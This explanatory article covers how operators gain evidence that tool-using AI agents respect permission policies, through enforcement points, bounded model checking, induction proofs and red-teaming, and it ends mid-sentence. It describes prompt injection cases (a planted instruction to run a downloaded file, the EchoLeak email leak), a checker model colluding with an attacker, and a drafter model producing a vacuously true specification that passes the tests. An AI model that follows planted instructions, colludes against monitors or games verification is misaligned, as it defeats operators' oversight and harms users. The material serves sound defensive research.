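# Formal verification and red-teaming as evidence that AI agents are safe

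## Agents, permissions and two kinds of safety evidence

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act through tools over many steps. Unlike a chatbot, an agent with a payment tool can issue refunds. The operator, the organisation or person that deploys the agent and decides what it may do, therefore needs evidence that the agent will not take forbidden actions. The two main ways to get this evidence are formal verification and red-teaming. In formal verification, engineers write a mathematical description of the system and prove statements about that description. In red-teaming, people or programs attack the real system and count how often it fails. Both methods are older than AI agents. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for instance, uses automated proof to work out who can reach resources in its cloud, according to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop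 AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

By late 2026 companies were weighing whether to let agents move money and change bookings unsupervised. *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) reports a conference speech by the AWS chief executive, Matt Garman, launching Greenlight, a service that checks agents' tool calls against approved rules. Garman said that an error rate of 0.1% leaves only about a 35% chance of completing 1,000 loops without a mistake. The exact figure is nearer 37%, assuming that errors are independent. *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí* (Computertrends) gives AWS's airline example, in which a 1% error rate across 100,000 booking changes a day could strand 1,000 passengers.

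### The agent loop

Suppose an airline runs a customer-service agent with tools to look up bookings, change them, issue refunds and send messages. A passenger writes that the airline has cancelled her flight and asks for her money back.

The surrounding software first assembles a text for the language model containing the airline's instructions, a description of each tool and the passenger's message. The language model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run an operation. In *Agentao* (2026), which presents one example of such software, a call contains an identifier, the tool's name and its arguments, so here it would name the look-up tool and give the booking reference. The software checks the call, runs it and adds the result (flight cancelled, $300 paid) to the text. The language model reads the updated text and proposes the next call, perhaps a refund of $300. *SoK* (Dehghantanha,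 2026) describes this loop as repeating until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses to continue.

The language model never accesses the airline's accounts directly. It outputs text, and other software acts on that text. Dehghantanha concludes that engineers should treat the model as an untrusted generator of code and validate its output before anything runs. Requests to read data need as much care as requests to change it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) counts any request by the model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit as a tool invocation, because the operator may not have authorised even a low-risk look-up.

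Each turn of the loop also adds to a history. *AgentBoundary* (2026) represents this history as the user's request and the first observation, followed by the agent's intermediate thoughts, its actions and the result of each action. The next proposal depends on the whole history, so a small early mistake can have larger effects later. If the first look-up returns the wrong passenger's booking, the refund goes to a stranger even if every later step is correct.

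### Prompt injection

The language model receives both the operator's instructions and the material it has retrieved as text. An attacker can exploit this by prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that the agent will read.

Dehghantanha gives the example of a coding assistant that can browse the web and run commands. A user asks it to find popular Python projects and set one up. An attacker has added a line to one project's description, addressed to the AI, telling it to download and execute a file. The language model may include that instruction in its plan and run the file, even though the user never asked for this. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, cite a comparable weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, a commercial product. The vulnerability, called EchoLeak and since patched, meant that a specially written email could expose sensitive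 data without the recipient clicking on anything.

A malicious instruction in outside text may lead a chatbot to write a misleading paragraph. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) attributes the danger of agents to their processing untrusted content while having authority to call tools that can have serious effects. Removing either condition would remove most of the problem, but an agent that reads no outside text or can't take significant actions is rarely worth deploying. Dehghantanha therefore advises operators to assume that the agent may follow any malicious instruction that reaches the language model, and to place their controls outside the model.

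### Permission policies and the enforcement point

The main control is a permission policy, the set of rules that fixes which tool calls the operator allows, with which arguments, how often and after which approvals. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) breaks a policy into a list of permitted tools, a list of permitted resources, and conditions on the call's arguments and the current state of the environment. A call that fails any of these checks violates the policy. For example, even if the airline's agent is allowed to use the refund tool and act on the passenger's booking, a $900 refund violates the policy if the limit is $500. *LedgerAgent* (2026) applies similar conditions to calls that would change a record, such as checks on who owns the record, what state it is in and whether the payment details match.

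A policy has no force until something applies it. The enforcement point is the software outside the language model that checks each tool call against the policy before the call runs. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026) sets out the procedure for one call:

1. The enforcement point intercepts the call, evaluates it against the policy and stored information such as budgets and past calls, and logs the decision.
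2. If the policy forbids the call, the agent gets an error. If the policy requires approval, the software asks for it, and a rejection likewise produces an error.
3. Otherwise the software cleans up the arguments where necessary and runs the tool.
4. It redacts the output, updates its stored information, logs the outcome and returns the result.

The enforcement point always makes the same decision for the same call, policy and stored information, which nobody can guarantee of a language model. It also differs from older access control, which governs who may reach which data. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the enforcement point can stop an agent from placing an order or moving funds even when the agent has lawful access to the data.

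All this holds only if every route to the tools passes through the check. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) warns that hiding a tool from the agent's list achieves little if the agent can still call it, and requires that the agent be unable to change, forge or bypass the policy. The paper also acknowledges that the enforcement point can withhold data from the language model and constrain the arguments of a call, but cannot control what the agent writes in its final reply. The airline's agent could still promise the passenger a refund that the policy blocks it from paying.

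Operators can also put the check in different places. Among the systems in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), some examine tool calls, one intercepts a browser's web requests, and another confines the processes that serve the tools. The place matters because a check on the refund call covers the amount and the booking reference, but not what the refund program then does internally.

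### Traces and safety properties

A trace is a sequence of tool calls and their results. In one possible trace, the airline's agent looks up booking AB12 and gets the result "cancelled, $300 paid", refunds $300 on AB12 and gets "done", then messages the passenger and gets "sent".

A safety property, such as "no booking ever receives two refunds", states that some bad event never happens on any trace. The trace above satisfies this property but would violate it if a second refund were added at the end. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) defines such properties as formulas in temporal logic, a notation for the order of events, and mentions the rule that authentication must come before access to data.

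*Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) contains a short proof of why whole sequences matter even though the enforcement point takes calls one at a time. Suppose two actions, *a* and *b*, are each harmless alone, but the operator forbids *a* followed by *b*. For example, *a* could be reading a customer's private file and *b* could be emailing an outside address. If a check uses only the current call and a fixed list of allowed actions, it has the same information when *b* arrives whether or not *a* came first. Allowing *b* would let the forbidden sequence through, while denying it would block a harmless email when *a* had not come first. A check therefore needs some record of past calls to be both safe and fully permissive, which is why the procedure above stores that information.

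### Two forms of conclusion

Formal verification means proving that a mathematical description of a system, called the formal model, satisfies a stated property. The model consists of a set of states and allowed steps. Model checking is the kind of formal verification in which software searches those states and steps for a violation. The version most relevant to agents limits the length of the executions it searches. In *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026), a solver checks, roughly, whether any execution of length at most *K* violates the property. It returns either an example of a violation, called a counterexample, or a proof that none exists within that bound.

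Model checking and enforcement may use the same policy, but a model checker examines in advance all the traces that the formal model allows up to the limit, while the enforcement point checks a single trace as it unfolds.

Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make the real system fail. Evaluators give the agent tasks and tools, try to make it misbehave (for example, by planting an instruction in an email) and apply a rule for what counts as a failure. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) uses 20 small programs as rules, which inspect a tool's name and arguments. One type flags the use of a sending tool when the recipient is an outsider whom nobody has approved. The rules also wrongly flagged between 1.4% and 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the language model.

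The two methods end in sentences of different kinds:

> No trace of this formal model, up to length *k*, violates the property.

> In *n* attempts against this system we saw *m* failures.

The proof concludes that every trace τ of the formal model *M* with length at most *k* satisfies the property φ. Suppose *M* had only the airline's four tools, callable in any order and without arguments or varying results. There would be 5,460 possible sequences of one to six calls. A proof with *k* = 6 would cover all of them, including those nobody would think to try, but it would not cover longer sequences.

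It would also apply only to *M*. *Agentic Model Checking* (2026), which applies the technique to program code, records a clean result as relative to the encoded specification, assumptions and abstractions. *Matoi* (2026) shows how much those can leave out. Its formal model has 35 named states, treats authentication as a simple input, and involves no network or database. The paper acknowledges that the model does not inspect what an actual receiver does with an action, so it cannot establish that effects hidden there are safe.

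The red-team sentence reports on *n* past attempts. Using *m*/*n* as a forecast requires further assumptions about how the evaluators chose their attacks and how future attackers will choose theirs. The attempts test the running system, with a particular language model, particular instructions and any faults in its tools, including faults that no one has written down. A failure in such a test has already happened in that system, whereas a counterexample from a model checker is a trace of the formal model, and someone still has to find out whether the real system would follow it.

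### What the evidence can be about

"The agent is safe" can refer to what the language model tends to propose, whether the enforcement software's decisions match the policy, or the effects in the world, such as whether the money moved and whether the passenger got home.

A working permission check can block a language model's bad proposal, but it can also allow a harmful one. Suppose the airline's agent reads an email with a planted instruction and proposes a $5,000 refund to the attacker, and the enforcement point blocks it. The language model behaved badly, but the software worked and no money moved. In another run, the language model proposes an ordinary refund within the limit, and the enforcement point correctly allows it. But the airline had reinstated the flight an hour earlier and the agent was using an old look-up, so the passenger gets both the refund and the seat. *Trust Is Not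 a Score* (2026) addresses cases like this second one. It calls deterministic permission checks "a genuine guarantee at the boundary" they govern, but identifies their limited scope as a weakness, because the policy may permit a call even though the evidence behind it is out of date.

Proofs about permissions are most directly evidence about the enforcement software. Oracle's *From AI Assistance to Governed AI Action* defines formal policy verification as checking structured action plans against formally specified policies, and states that this does not prove the language model or the whole agentic system correct. Red-teaming can provide evidence about any of the three, depending on what the evaluators count. *AgentBoundary* marks a run as unsafe if the agent proposes or executes a forbidden side effect, so the run with the blocked $5,000 refund would count as unsafe. An evaluator who counted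 only completed transfers would leave it out, and could report a lower failure rate from the same runs.

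## How bounded model checking examines an agent's permissions

Bounded model checking combines a formal model of the enforcement point and a safety property into one logical formula. A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true.

### The formula

The state, written *s*, holds everything on which the next decision depends. For the airline's agent, that would be the refunds left in its quota, the refunds each booking has already received, the labels on the data it has retrieved (public or confidential, say) and any approvals that a supervisor has issued and the agent has not yet used. Three conditions complete the description:

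- *I*(*s*), the start condition, is true if a session can begin in state *s*, with full quotas and no approvals.
- *T*(*s*, *s*′), the step relation, is true if one tool call can take the system from *s* to *s*′. The permission policy sits here. A refund within the quota leads to a state with one refund fewer, while a refund beyond it leaves the state as it was.
- *P*(*s*), the property, is true if *s* is acceptable, for example if no booking has received two refunds.

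A rule about the order of events also fits this form, as long as the state records the earlier event, such as "the agent has read a private file".

Engineers can build *T* from descriptions of the tools. *MANTRA* (2026), a system that generates compliance tests for agents and checks them with a solver, gives each tool pre-conditions and post-conditions. A call is possible only from a state that meets the tool's pre-conditions, and the state that follows the call has to agree with the post-conditions.

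For a bound of *k* steps, the formula is:

> *I*(s₀) ∧ *T*(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ *T*(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (¬*P*(s₀) ∨ … ∨ ¬*P*(sₖ))

The symbols ∧, ∨ and ¬ mean "and", "or" and "not". The formula describes a run in which the system starts in a legitimate state, takes *k* allowed steps, and breaks the property at some point.

If some choice of states and calls makes the formula true, the formula is satisfiable, and the solver returns that choice as the counterexample. If no choice makes it true, the formula is unsatisfiable, and no trace of the formal model with *k* or fewer steps violates *P*. A solver can also run out of time, which supports neither conclusion.

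The formula with *k* = 6 can miss a shorter violation if the formal model can get stuck. Suppose the third call breaks the property and no further call is possible. No trace of six steps then contains that violation. Letting a denied call leave the state unchanged avoids this, because every state then has a next step. Running the search at increasing lengths also avoids it, and *Formal Verification of Safety Properties Using Interpolation and k-induction* (2022) presents the method this way.

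### Where the language model went

*T*(*s*, *s*′) is true if *any* call leads from *s* to *s*′, and the solver can choose any call at each step. The formula does not describe the language model. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* treats the model as an adversary that can emit any output, and assumes only that every call passes through the enforcement point.

An unsatisfiable result is quite robust to prompt injection and to replacing the language model. Either can change which calls the agent proposes, but the proof already covers every call that the formal model can express. However, the formula contains no probabilities, so the solver may return a counterexample that any language model would be extremely unlikely to produce.

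Tool results and human approvals are choices too, though engineers usually restrict them to a finite list. A proof does not cover results that the engineers left off the list.

### A permission that breaks a workflow

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) gives an example small enough to work by hand. Agenra consists of a language for writing agents' permission policies and an enforcement point that applies them. In the example, an agent has to delete two objects, A and B, once each. The policy is an ordered list of grants, each of which allows one deletion. For every call, the enforcement point goes down the list and uses up the first remaining grant that covers the object.

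The old policy has the grants [B] and [A], in that order. A developer then widens the first one to [A or B], which looks harmless, since it only adds a permission. There are four possible traces of two calls:

| Calls | Old policy: [B], [A] | Revised policy: [A or B], [A] |
|---|---|---|
| A, A | Blocked. The first call uses [A], and [B] does not cover the second | **Allowed.** The calls use [A or B], then [A] |
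| A, B | Allowed. The calls use [A], then [B] | **Blocked.** The first call uses [A or B], and [A] does not cover B |
| B, A | Allowed. The calls use [B], then [A] | Allowed. The calls use [A or B], then [A] |
| B, B | Blocked. The first call uses [B], and [A] does not cover the second | Blocked. The first call uses [A or B], and [A] does not cover the second |

The revision lets the agent delete A twice, which the task forbids, and stops it from deleting A and then B, which the task requires.

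In this example, each state in the formula consists of four numbers, the uses left on each grant (*g*₁ and *g*₂) and the deletions so far (*a* and *b*). Sessions start at *g*₁ = *g*₂ = 1 and *a* = *b* = 0, and the property is that neither *a* nor *b* exceeds 1. With *k* = 2, the formula for the old policy is unsatisfiable. For the revised policy, the solver finds the trace AA, whose states, in the order (*g*₁, *g*₂, *a*, *b*), are (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 2, 0).

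The same formula will never reveal the lost trace AB, because blocking a useful call doesn't violate a safety property. To find it, engineers can put both policies in one formula, apply them to the same calls, and search for a trace that the old policy allows and the new one denies. *MANTRA* makes this kind of comparison in both directions, between its generated tests and a formal description of the rules.

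Checking single requests misses both faults. In a fresh session, both policies allow the agent to delete either A or B, so the revised policy covers every request that the old one covered. A test run that deletes B and then A also succeeds. The revision changes which grant the first deletion of A uses up, and this affects only the second call. When Shivakumar and colleagues tested the revision, it passed the request-by-request comparison and the B-then-A run but failed two of the six workflows that the task required.

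Choosing grants more cleverly solves only part of the problem. If the enforcement point uses [A] for the first deletion of A and keeps [A or B] for later, it allows AB, but it still allows AA. No choice rule works in general. With the grants [A or B] and [A or C], for example, the enforcement point must use up one of them when a call for A arrives, before the next call, which could be for B or C. Either choice blocks a workflow that could have succeeded. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this argument to earlier work on digital-rights licences, where the same problem arose.

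### Agenra's workflow search

Agenra's core is written in Lean, a programming language that can also check proofs of theorems. The workflow search calls the same Lean functions that check live calls, but uses listed results in place of the real tools. This removes one common source of error, because nobody has to write and maintain a second description of the enforcement point.

The search starts from a fresh task and tries every approval a reviewer could give and every call, with every combination of earlier results as arguments and every listed outcome. It then continues from each new state until it reaches the bound. Each admitted call or approval counts as one event. Denied calls change nothing. If the enforcement point admits a call but the tool fails to carry it out, the call keeps its charge and that branch ends.

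The central Lean theorem concerns *R*, the set of states that a completed search returns:

> *s* ∈ *R* if and only if the formal model can reach *s* from s₀ in at most *k* events.

The "if" half means that the search finds every state the formal model can reach within the bound, so if *R* contains no bad state, none is reachable within the bound. The "only if" half means that the formal model can reach every violation the search reports. The theorem covers only the search over the listed outcomes, so the surrounding Python code still has to be trusted.

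Shivakumar and colleagues tried the search on an agent that has to send the public fields of a private report to Alice, at most once. A delivery takes six events: the agent reads the report, strips out the private fields, looks Alice up, extracts her address, gets an approval and sends the message. With a bound of four or five events, the search found neither a violation nor a delivery, so it labelled the result vacuous. At six events, it found a delivery and still no violation. When they raised the sending quota from one to two and searched to eight events, the search returned a trace with a second, separately approved send.

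### Guarantees without a length limit

When a policy changes, Agenra first looks for a certificate that the revised policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed, at every finite length. Agenra calls such a revision *preserving*. A certificate is stronger evidence than a bounded search, which Agenra falls back on when it finds no certificate.

The certificate is a relation between the counters under the old policy and those under the new one. Lean checks that the starting counters are related. It also checks that, from any related pair, the new policy allows every call the old one allows, and that the counters are still related after the call. By induction, the new policy allows every sequence of calls that the old one allowed.

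For an increase in quotas, the relation is "every grant has at least as many uses left under the new policy as under the old". Suppose the old policy allows a call by using grant number *j*. The new policy then uses either *j* or an earlier grant. If it uses *j*, both counters for *j* fall by one and the relation still holds. If it uses an earlier grant, the old policy's counter for that grant must already be zero, since otherwise the old policy would have used that grant too. The new policy's counter can therefore fall by one without dropping below the old one.

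No such relation exists for the deletion example. After one deletion of A, the old policy has [B] left and the revised one has [A] left, so a call for B succeeds only under the old policy.

The certificates were tested on 51 revisions: all 24 orderings of a policy with four grants, plus edits that added or removed grants or changed quotas, resources, arguments or look-up rules. A separate program, with its own matching and charging rules, established the right answers by exploring every sequence that each policy admitted. The exploration ends because the quotas are finite. The program classed 21 revisions as preserving and 30 as not.

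The checks certified all 21 and none of the 30. Simple structural rules, such as "this revision only raises quotas", covered 16 of the 21. The other five needed a relation generated by Python code and checked by Lean. For each of the 30, a specific lost workflow was also found and confirmed on both versions of the enforcement point.

The 21 out of 21 is more informative than the zero out of 30. The Lean proofs already rule out certifying a revision that loses a workflow, provided that their assumptions hold, so the zero mainly suggests that the surrounding code works. No theorem guarantees that the checks will recognise every preserving revision. But the researchers wrote the revisions themselves, and they say that the set is not a representative sample of real maintenance. One change did come from the open-source app builder Dyad, which had raised its agent's quota of free messages from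 five to ten. The checker certified it for successful messages within one quota window.

A revised policy can preserve old workflows and still be unsafe. Adding a second [A] grant to the end of the original deletion policy keeps every old sequence but also allows AA. Raising the sending quota in the report task likewise yields a certificate that old workflows are preserved, even though it permits the second message. An operator who revises a policy therefore needs to check both preservation and safety.

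### How the number of traces grows

*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* considers an agent with ten declared capabilities, plus one symbol for anything else it might attempt. With 11 options at each of eight steps, there are 11⁸, or 214,358,881, possible traces, which a computer can list. But the paper also suggests a bound of around 100 calls, and 11¹⁰⁰ is a 105-digit number, far too many traces to list. It says that Z3, a widely used solver, settles instances of that size in seconds, but the checker released with it lists traces one by one instead of using Z3.

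For the report task with a quota of one, Agenra's search visited 66,575 nodes in 0.8 seconds with a bound of six events. With a bound of eight, it visited 12,334,711 nodes in 154 seconds, about 185 times as many nodes for two more events. Memory use stayed at around 35 MiB because the program stored only the branch it was exploring, but it still had to visit every node.

A solver can avoid such a list. The formula for eight steps contains eight copies of *T*, so its size grows in proportion to the bound, even though the number of traces grows exponentially. The solver fixes a few values and works out what follows from them. When it reaches a contradiction, it records the combination that caused it. In the revised deletion policy, once the solver has derived that no call can delete B after A or B is gone, it can rule out every trace containing such a deletion. This often saves a great deal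 of work, although the time still grows exponentially in the worst case.

The other technique is to merge states. If two traces end in the same state, the same continuations are possible from both, so the search needs to continue from only one. Suppose an agent has ten capabilities and may use each of them once. There are 1,814,400 possible sequences of eight admitted calls, but they end in only 45 states, one for each pair of unused capabilities. Merging is sound only if the state includes everything that the policy and the property depend on. If a rule forbids emailing after reading a private file, the state must record whether the read has happened, so fewer traces end in the same state. Agenra's workflow search keeps the whole history and does not merge states.

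In addition to the Lean search, Agenra can translate a restricted class of policies into formulas for the Z3 solver. Which approach is faster depends on the problem. In earlier runs by Shivakumar and colleagues, direct search was faster than the solver in all 126 tests on applications, but neither was consistently faster in 108 tests on the enforcement point alone.

### What lies beyond the bound

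Suppose the airline's enforcement point stores only the last eight calls, and refuses a refund if they include an earlier refund on the same booking. The agent can issue a refund, make eight look-ups and issue the refund again. That trace has ten calls, so a search with *k* = 9 reports no violation and a search with *k* = 10 finds one. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* says that in its basic form the method finds counterexamples but doesn't prove systems correct.

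If the state space is finite, one way to remove the limit is to search all of it. The old deletion policy has only four reachable states, depending on which grants the agent has used, and two calls are enough to reach any of them, so a search with *k* = 2 covers every state that a session of any length could reach. The number of steps needed to reach every reachable state is called the diameter. According to *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024), a bounded proof up to the diameter gives an unbounded guarantee for simple safety properties.

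The diameter is hard to determine. The same work notes that finding the smallest sufficient bound is in general as hard as checking the unbounded system. A common substitute is the length of the longest path that never repeats a state. This is always a safe bound, but *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) points out that it can be exponentially larger than the diameter and is also hard to compute. A state with 20 independent yes-or-no entries has more than a million possible values.

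Another way is *k*-induction, which extends ordinary mathematical induction to several steps. It has two parts:

1. The base case is a bounded search that finds no violation in the first *k* states of any session.
2. The induction step shows that after any *k* consecutive states that satisfy *P*, the next state satisfies *P* too.

If both parts hold, *P* holds forever. A solver also checks the second part, by looking for *k* good states followed by a bad one. These states need not be reachable from the start, so the step can fail even when the system is safe.

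The old deletion policy has this problem. The solver can start from a state in which the agent has already deleted A once and the grant [A] is still unused. No session reaches this state, but it satisfies the property, and one more deletion violates the property. A larger *k* alone doesn't help, because the solver can pad the sequence with denied calls that change nothing. Forbidding repeated states removes the padding, and the induction step then succeeds at *k* = 3. *Formalizing the Soundness of the Encoding Methods of SAT-based Model Checking* (2020) contains a formal proof that induction over such loop-free paths is valid.

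Another option is to strengthen the property. In every reachable state of the old policy, the number of deletions of A plus the number of uses left on [A] equals one. Each deletion adds one to the first number and subtracts one from the second, so the sum never changes, and *k* = 1 is enough. A statement like this, true at the start and kept true by every step, is an inductive invariant. Some verifiers search for invariants automatically. *Theta as a Horn Solver* (2025) describes a verifier that combines bounded search, a check for finite state spaces, *k*-induction and a method for constructing invariants.

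The remaining option is a deductive proof, in which a person or a program supplies the argument and a proof checker verifies it. Agenra's preservation certificates work this way, as does its theorem that no grant exceeds its quota, however many calls the agent makes. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* proposes a similar proof using a programming language's type system. The function that passes calls to real systems accepts only calls whose capability is on the declared list, so the compiler rejects any program that could pass on other calls. The guarantee doesn't depend on earlier calls, so it can't cover a limit such as "one refund per booking". Deductive proofs are also less informative than searches when they fail. When Agenra finds no certificate, the revision may be harmful, or it may be fine but the checks can't recognise that.

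### Checking a workflow graph

Some software for building agents, such as LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK, leaves less for the language model to decide because developers can lay out an agent's work as a graph. The graph's nodes are steps (a language model call, a tool, a branching point or a human review), and its arrows show which step may follow which. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that extracts this graph from the developer's code and checks it against rules about the order of steps.

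The program, Agentproof, compiles each rule into a finite automaton, a small machine that reads events one at a time and moves between a few states, one of which means "violated". The rule "never call the tool that drops a table" needs only two states. Agentproof then walks through the graph and the automaton together, recording each pair of node and automaton state it reaches. If a pair contains the violated state, the path to that pair is the counterexample.

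The search has at most |*V*| × |*Q*| pairs to visit, where |*V*| is the number of nodes and |*Q*| the number of automaton states, so it ends even if the graph has loops. If it finds no violation, that result holds for paths of every length. The largest case tested had 12 nodes and two automaton states, or 24 pairs, compared with the 12 million nodes of Agenra's search. A separate check deletes every human-review node from the graph and tests whether a sensitive tool is still reachable. If one is, some path reaches it without human review.

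Xavier and colleagues prove that a clean result covers every path through the graph. False alarms remain possible because the program treats every branch as open, even when its conditions could never hold, and they did not measure how often this happens. They tested 18 workflows that they had written themselves with deliberate defects. Five had structural faults, such as a step with no way out, and ten had no human review. Checks on order found every violation that ten random runs per workflow had found for the same kinds of rule, plus one that those runs had missed. These results show that the checks work, but give little evidence of how common such faults are in practice.

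Agentproof's rule that a human review must follow a drafted email counts as violated only if a second draft comes before the review. A workflow that drafts one email, sends it and stops without any review would therefore pass. The check that deletes the review nodes would catch this case if the developer had marked sending as sensitive.

Agentproof is fast because it leaves out most of what Agenra tracks. Its events name tools and kinds of action but not quotas, recipients or amounts, so it could not detect that the widened deletion grant destroyed a workflow. It is also useful only when the graph rules out some orders of tool calls. The airline's agent may choose any tool at any turn, so its graph is one language model node with arrows to every tool and back. Every order of calls is a path through that graph, and Agentproof would report that the agent can drop a table or pay a refund even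 if the enforcement point blocks both.

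## Which safety claims a proof about permissions can support

A solver can look only for violations expressed in the formal model's terms. For an agent's permissions, those terms are tool calls, their arguments and results, and the state that the enforcement point stores. They can express "No booking ever receives two refunds" but not "The agent never misleads a passenger", because nothing in the state records whether a passenger believes something false. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) calls a property boundary-enforceable if it depends only on the agent's actions, their arguments, the outside events they cause and the state of the system.

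### Claims that fit

| Claim | Airline example | What the state must record |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden operation | The agent never deletes a customer's account | Nothing |
| Quota | No booking receives two refunds | Refunds so far on each booking |
| Required approval | No refund above $200 goes out without a supervisor's approval | Each unused approval and the call it covers |
| Order of steps | No booking changes before the customer logs in | Whether the login succeeded, and for whom |
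| Data flow | No passport data goes to an outside address | Which data the agent has read |

If an approval names only the tool, the agent can get consent for one refund and use it to issue a different one. To prevent this, *LeanGuard* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, ties each approval to one call, its exact arguments and the current state of the records, and lets the agent use it only once.

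Claims about data flow are harder to prove because the language model handles the data between reading and sending. Once it has read a passport number, any text it writes later could contain that number, perhaps reversed or spelled out in words. A filter that searches outgoing messages for the digits would miss those forms. Engineers can prove a coarser claim, that the enforcement point refuses every message to an outside address after the agent reads passport data. The operator can relax that rule if ordinary software handles the data and the language model never sees it.

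Each of the five claims is that something never happens. A proof that allows the language model any output can't establish that the agent *will* do something, such as pay every valid refund, because the model could do nothing.

### Claims that do not fit

An agent can cause harm through its advice alone, without calling a tool. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of attacks on agents. In the medical tasks, LeanGuard cut the success rate to zero for the three kinds of direct attack that needed a tool call. The other five kinds, including manipulated diagnoses and ignored allergies, still succeeded in 21.4% to 37.0% of cases because the agent could do the damage in its reply.

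An operator can move some of this text inside the boundary by making the agent choose its replies from approved templates. A proof could then show that the agent never promises a refund above the limit, but the agent could no longer answer unusual questions. Widening the interface reduces what a proof can cover. Moon and Varshney warn that if the agent has a general-purpose shell command, the guarantee is no stronger than what the shell allows.

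A proof about permissions also cannot rule out a permitted action taken for a bad reason. The agent may cancel booking AB12 because the passenger asked or because it followed instructions in a planted email, and the cancellation call is the same in both cases. The operator can require the passenger to confirm on a separate screen, so that the enforcement point can check for a recorded confirmation, but it still cannot check the agent's reason.

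Some harm also occurs only outside the system. A hundred permitted rebookings might fill the last flight of the day and strand passengers arriving on a delayed connecting flight. Unless the state includes the remaining seats and the delayed passengers, no property can refer to them.

### A refund within the limit, paid to a fraudster

Suppose the airline's agent pays a $300 refund to someone who has taken over a passenger's account. The amount is within the limit, the booking exists and the login succeeded. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that can't observe what the operator intends to authorise, so it relies on four recorded facts: the token is valid, the action is within the permitted scope, the task came from a source with the authority to request it, and the task's contract covers the action. The paper calls an unauthorised action that passes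 all four checks, such as this refund, *contract-invisible*.

A rule can block some of these actions if it checks more facts. If refunds may go only to the card that paid for the booking, a thief who controls the account can't redirect the money, but the rule doesn't stop a passenger who lies about why she missed her flight. The airline could also buy a fraud score from an outside service and refuse refunds above some limit. A proof would then establish that no refund scoring above the limit goes out, but the airline could find out how many fraudsters score below it only by measuring.

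A proof can still limit the damage. If an agent can issue at most 20 refunds a day of up to $500 each, it can't lose more than $10,000 a day through refunds, whatever its reasons and whoever receives the money. This limit holds only if the system keeps the refund count from one session to the next. Wu and colleagues point out that common safeguards reset their safety records at the start of every run, so an attacker can spread an attack over several runs.

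Their own system, LoopHarness, keeps its records, and they prove a limit on the expected number of unauthorised irreversible actions that does not grow with the number of runs. One part of the limit comes from a fixed rule and holds even if the language model that checks the agent's work colludes with the attacker. The other part is inversely proportional to the checker's minimum detection rate, so the total limit depends on an estimate of that rate.

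### A proof about the software around the language model

Moon and Varshney apply these ideas to PocketFlow, a small open-source framework for building agents. Developers describe a workflow as a graph, and PocketFlow's dispatch loop moves from node to node according to the actions it receives. The proof covers three rules: the agent reads only files inside its workspace, calls only tools on an approved list, and stops after a fixed number of steps. Moon and Varshney wrote the proof in Dafny, a programming language with a verifier that checks code against stated conditions.

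The Dafny code represents the language model as a method with no body. The declaration specifies only the type of its result, `Action`, which has four variants. The verifier can't assume anything else about the result, so it accepts the program only if the rules hold for every possible action.

The argument compares two state machines. The abstract machine *A* specifies what the software may do, and the concrete machine *C* describes what PocketFlow's loop does. Each step takes an action from the language model and produces an event, such as a file read or a refusal. The proof rests on four facts:

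1. For every sequence of actions, every step of *A* obeys the policy.
2. The starting states of *A* and *C* correspond.
3. From corresponding states, *A* can match every step of *C* using the same action, and the resulting states correspond again.
4. If a step of *A* obeys the policy, so does the matching step of *C*.

By the second and third facts, *A* can follow *C* through any sequence of actions. The first fact ensures that the steps of *A* obey the policy, and the fourth implies that the steps of *C* do too. The sequence can have any length, so the result needs no bound *k*. Dafny then compiles the verified loop into the Python program that the agent uses. The proof assumes that every outside effect passes through this loop.

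Specifications like these take specialists a long time to write, so Moon and Varshney had two versions of the language model Claude draft them. A model given the code may write a specification that only restates what the code does. For example, "the loop reads the files that it reads" is true of any program, including one that leaks everything. The step that writes the safety property is therefore given a description of the interface and a template, but not the implementation. A later step is given the code but can't weaken the property.

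Moon and Varshney call this an information barrier and argue that, given the interface, the template and the language model's weights, the property can't depend on the code. But PocketFlow is public, and the weights may already contain some of its code from training. A property can also be empty without copying anything. Each draft must therefore pass three automatic tests:

- It has to parse and type-check within 30 seconds.
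- Dafny has to reject a version of the proof that lacks its main supporting invariant and the bodies of its lemmas. If that version passed, the specification would demand almost nothing.
- Dafny has to reject a version into which a language model has inserted a plausible mistake.

The trial used two workflows, one that reads files and one that retrieves documents before answering. Each ran once with the barrier and once without it. Every path passed the three tests, and Dafny completed all the proofs in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds per path. A run used 1.6 to 3.4 million tokens, the units of text that language models process. Runs without the barrier used 25% to 56% more tokens because the drafter also had to read the code.

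In the document workflow, the template had a list of past tool calls and a list of approved tools, but nothing for documents. With the barrier, the drafter entered each document as if it were a tool call, so the check worked but had an odd name. Without the barrier, the drafter noticed the mismatch and left the list of tool calls empty. The property "every tool call on the list is approved" then held because the list had no entries. Dafny accepted the proof and all three tests passed, although nothing controlled which documents the agent read. Moon and Varshney propose another test that confirms each part of the property has something to check.

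Four runs on a framework advertised as having 100 lines of code show that the method can work, but Moon and Varshney leave open whether it scales to frameworks with dozens of action types.

### A proved decision on each call

LeanGuard's proof concerns the program that admits or refuses each call. Its policies, written in Lean, consist of permits, requirements and prohibitions. For a call in context *c*, the decision is:

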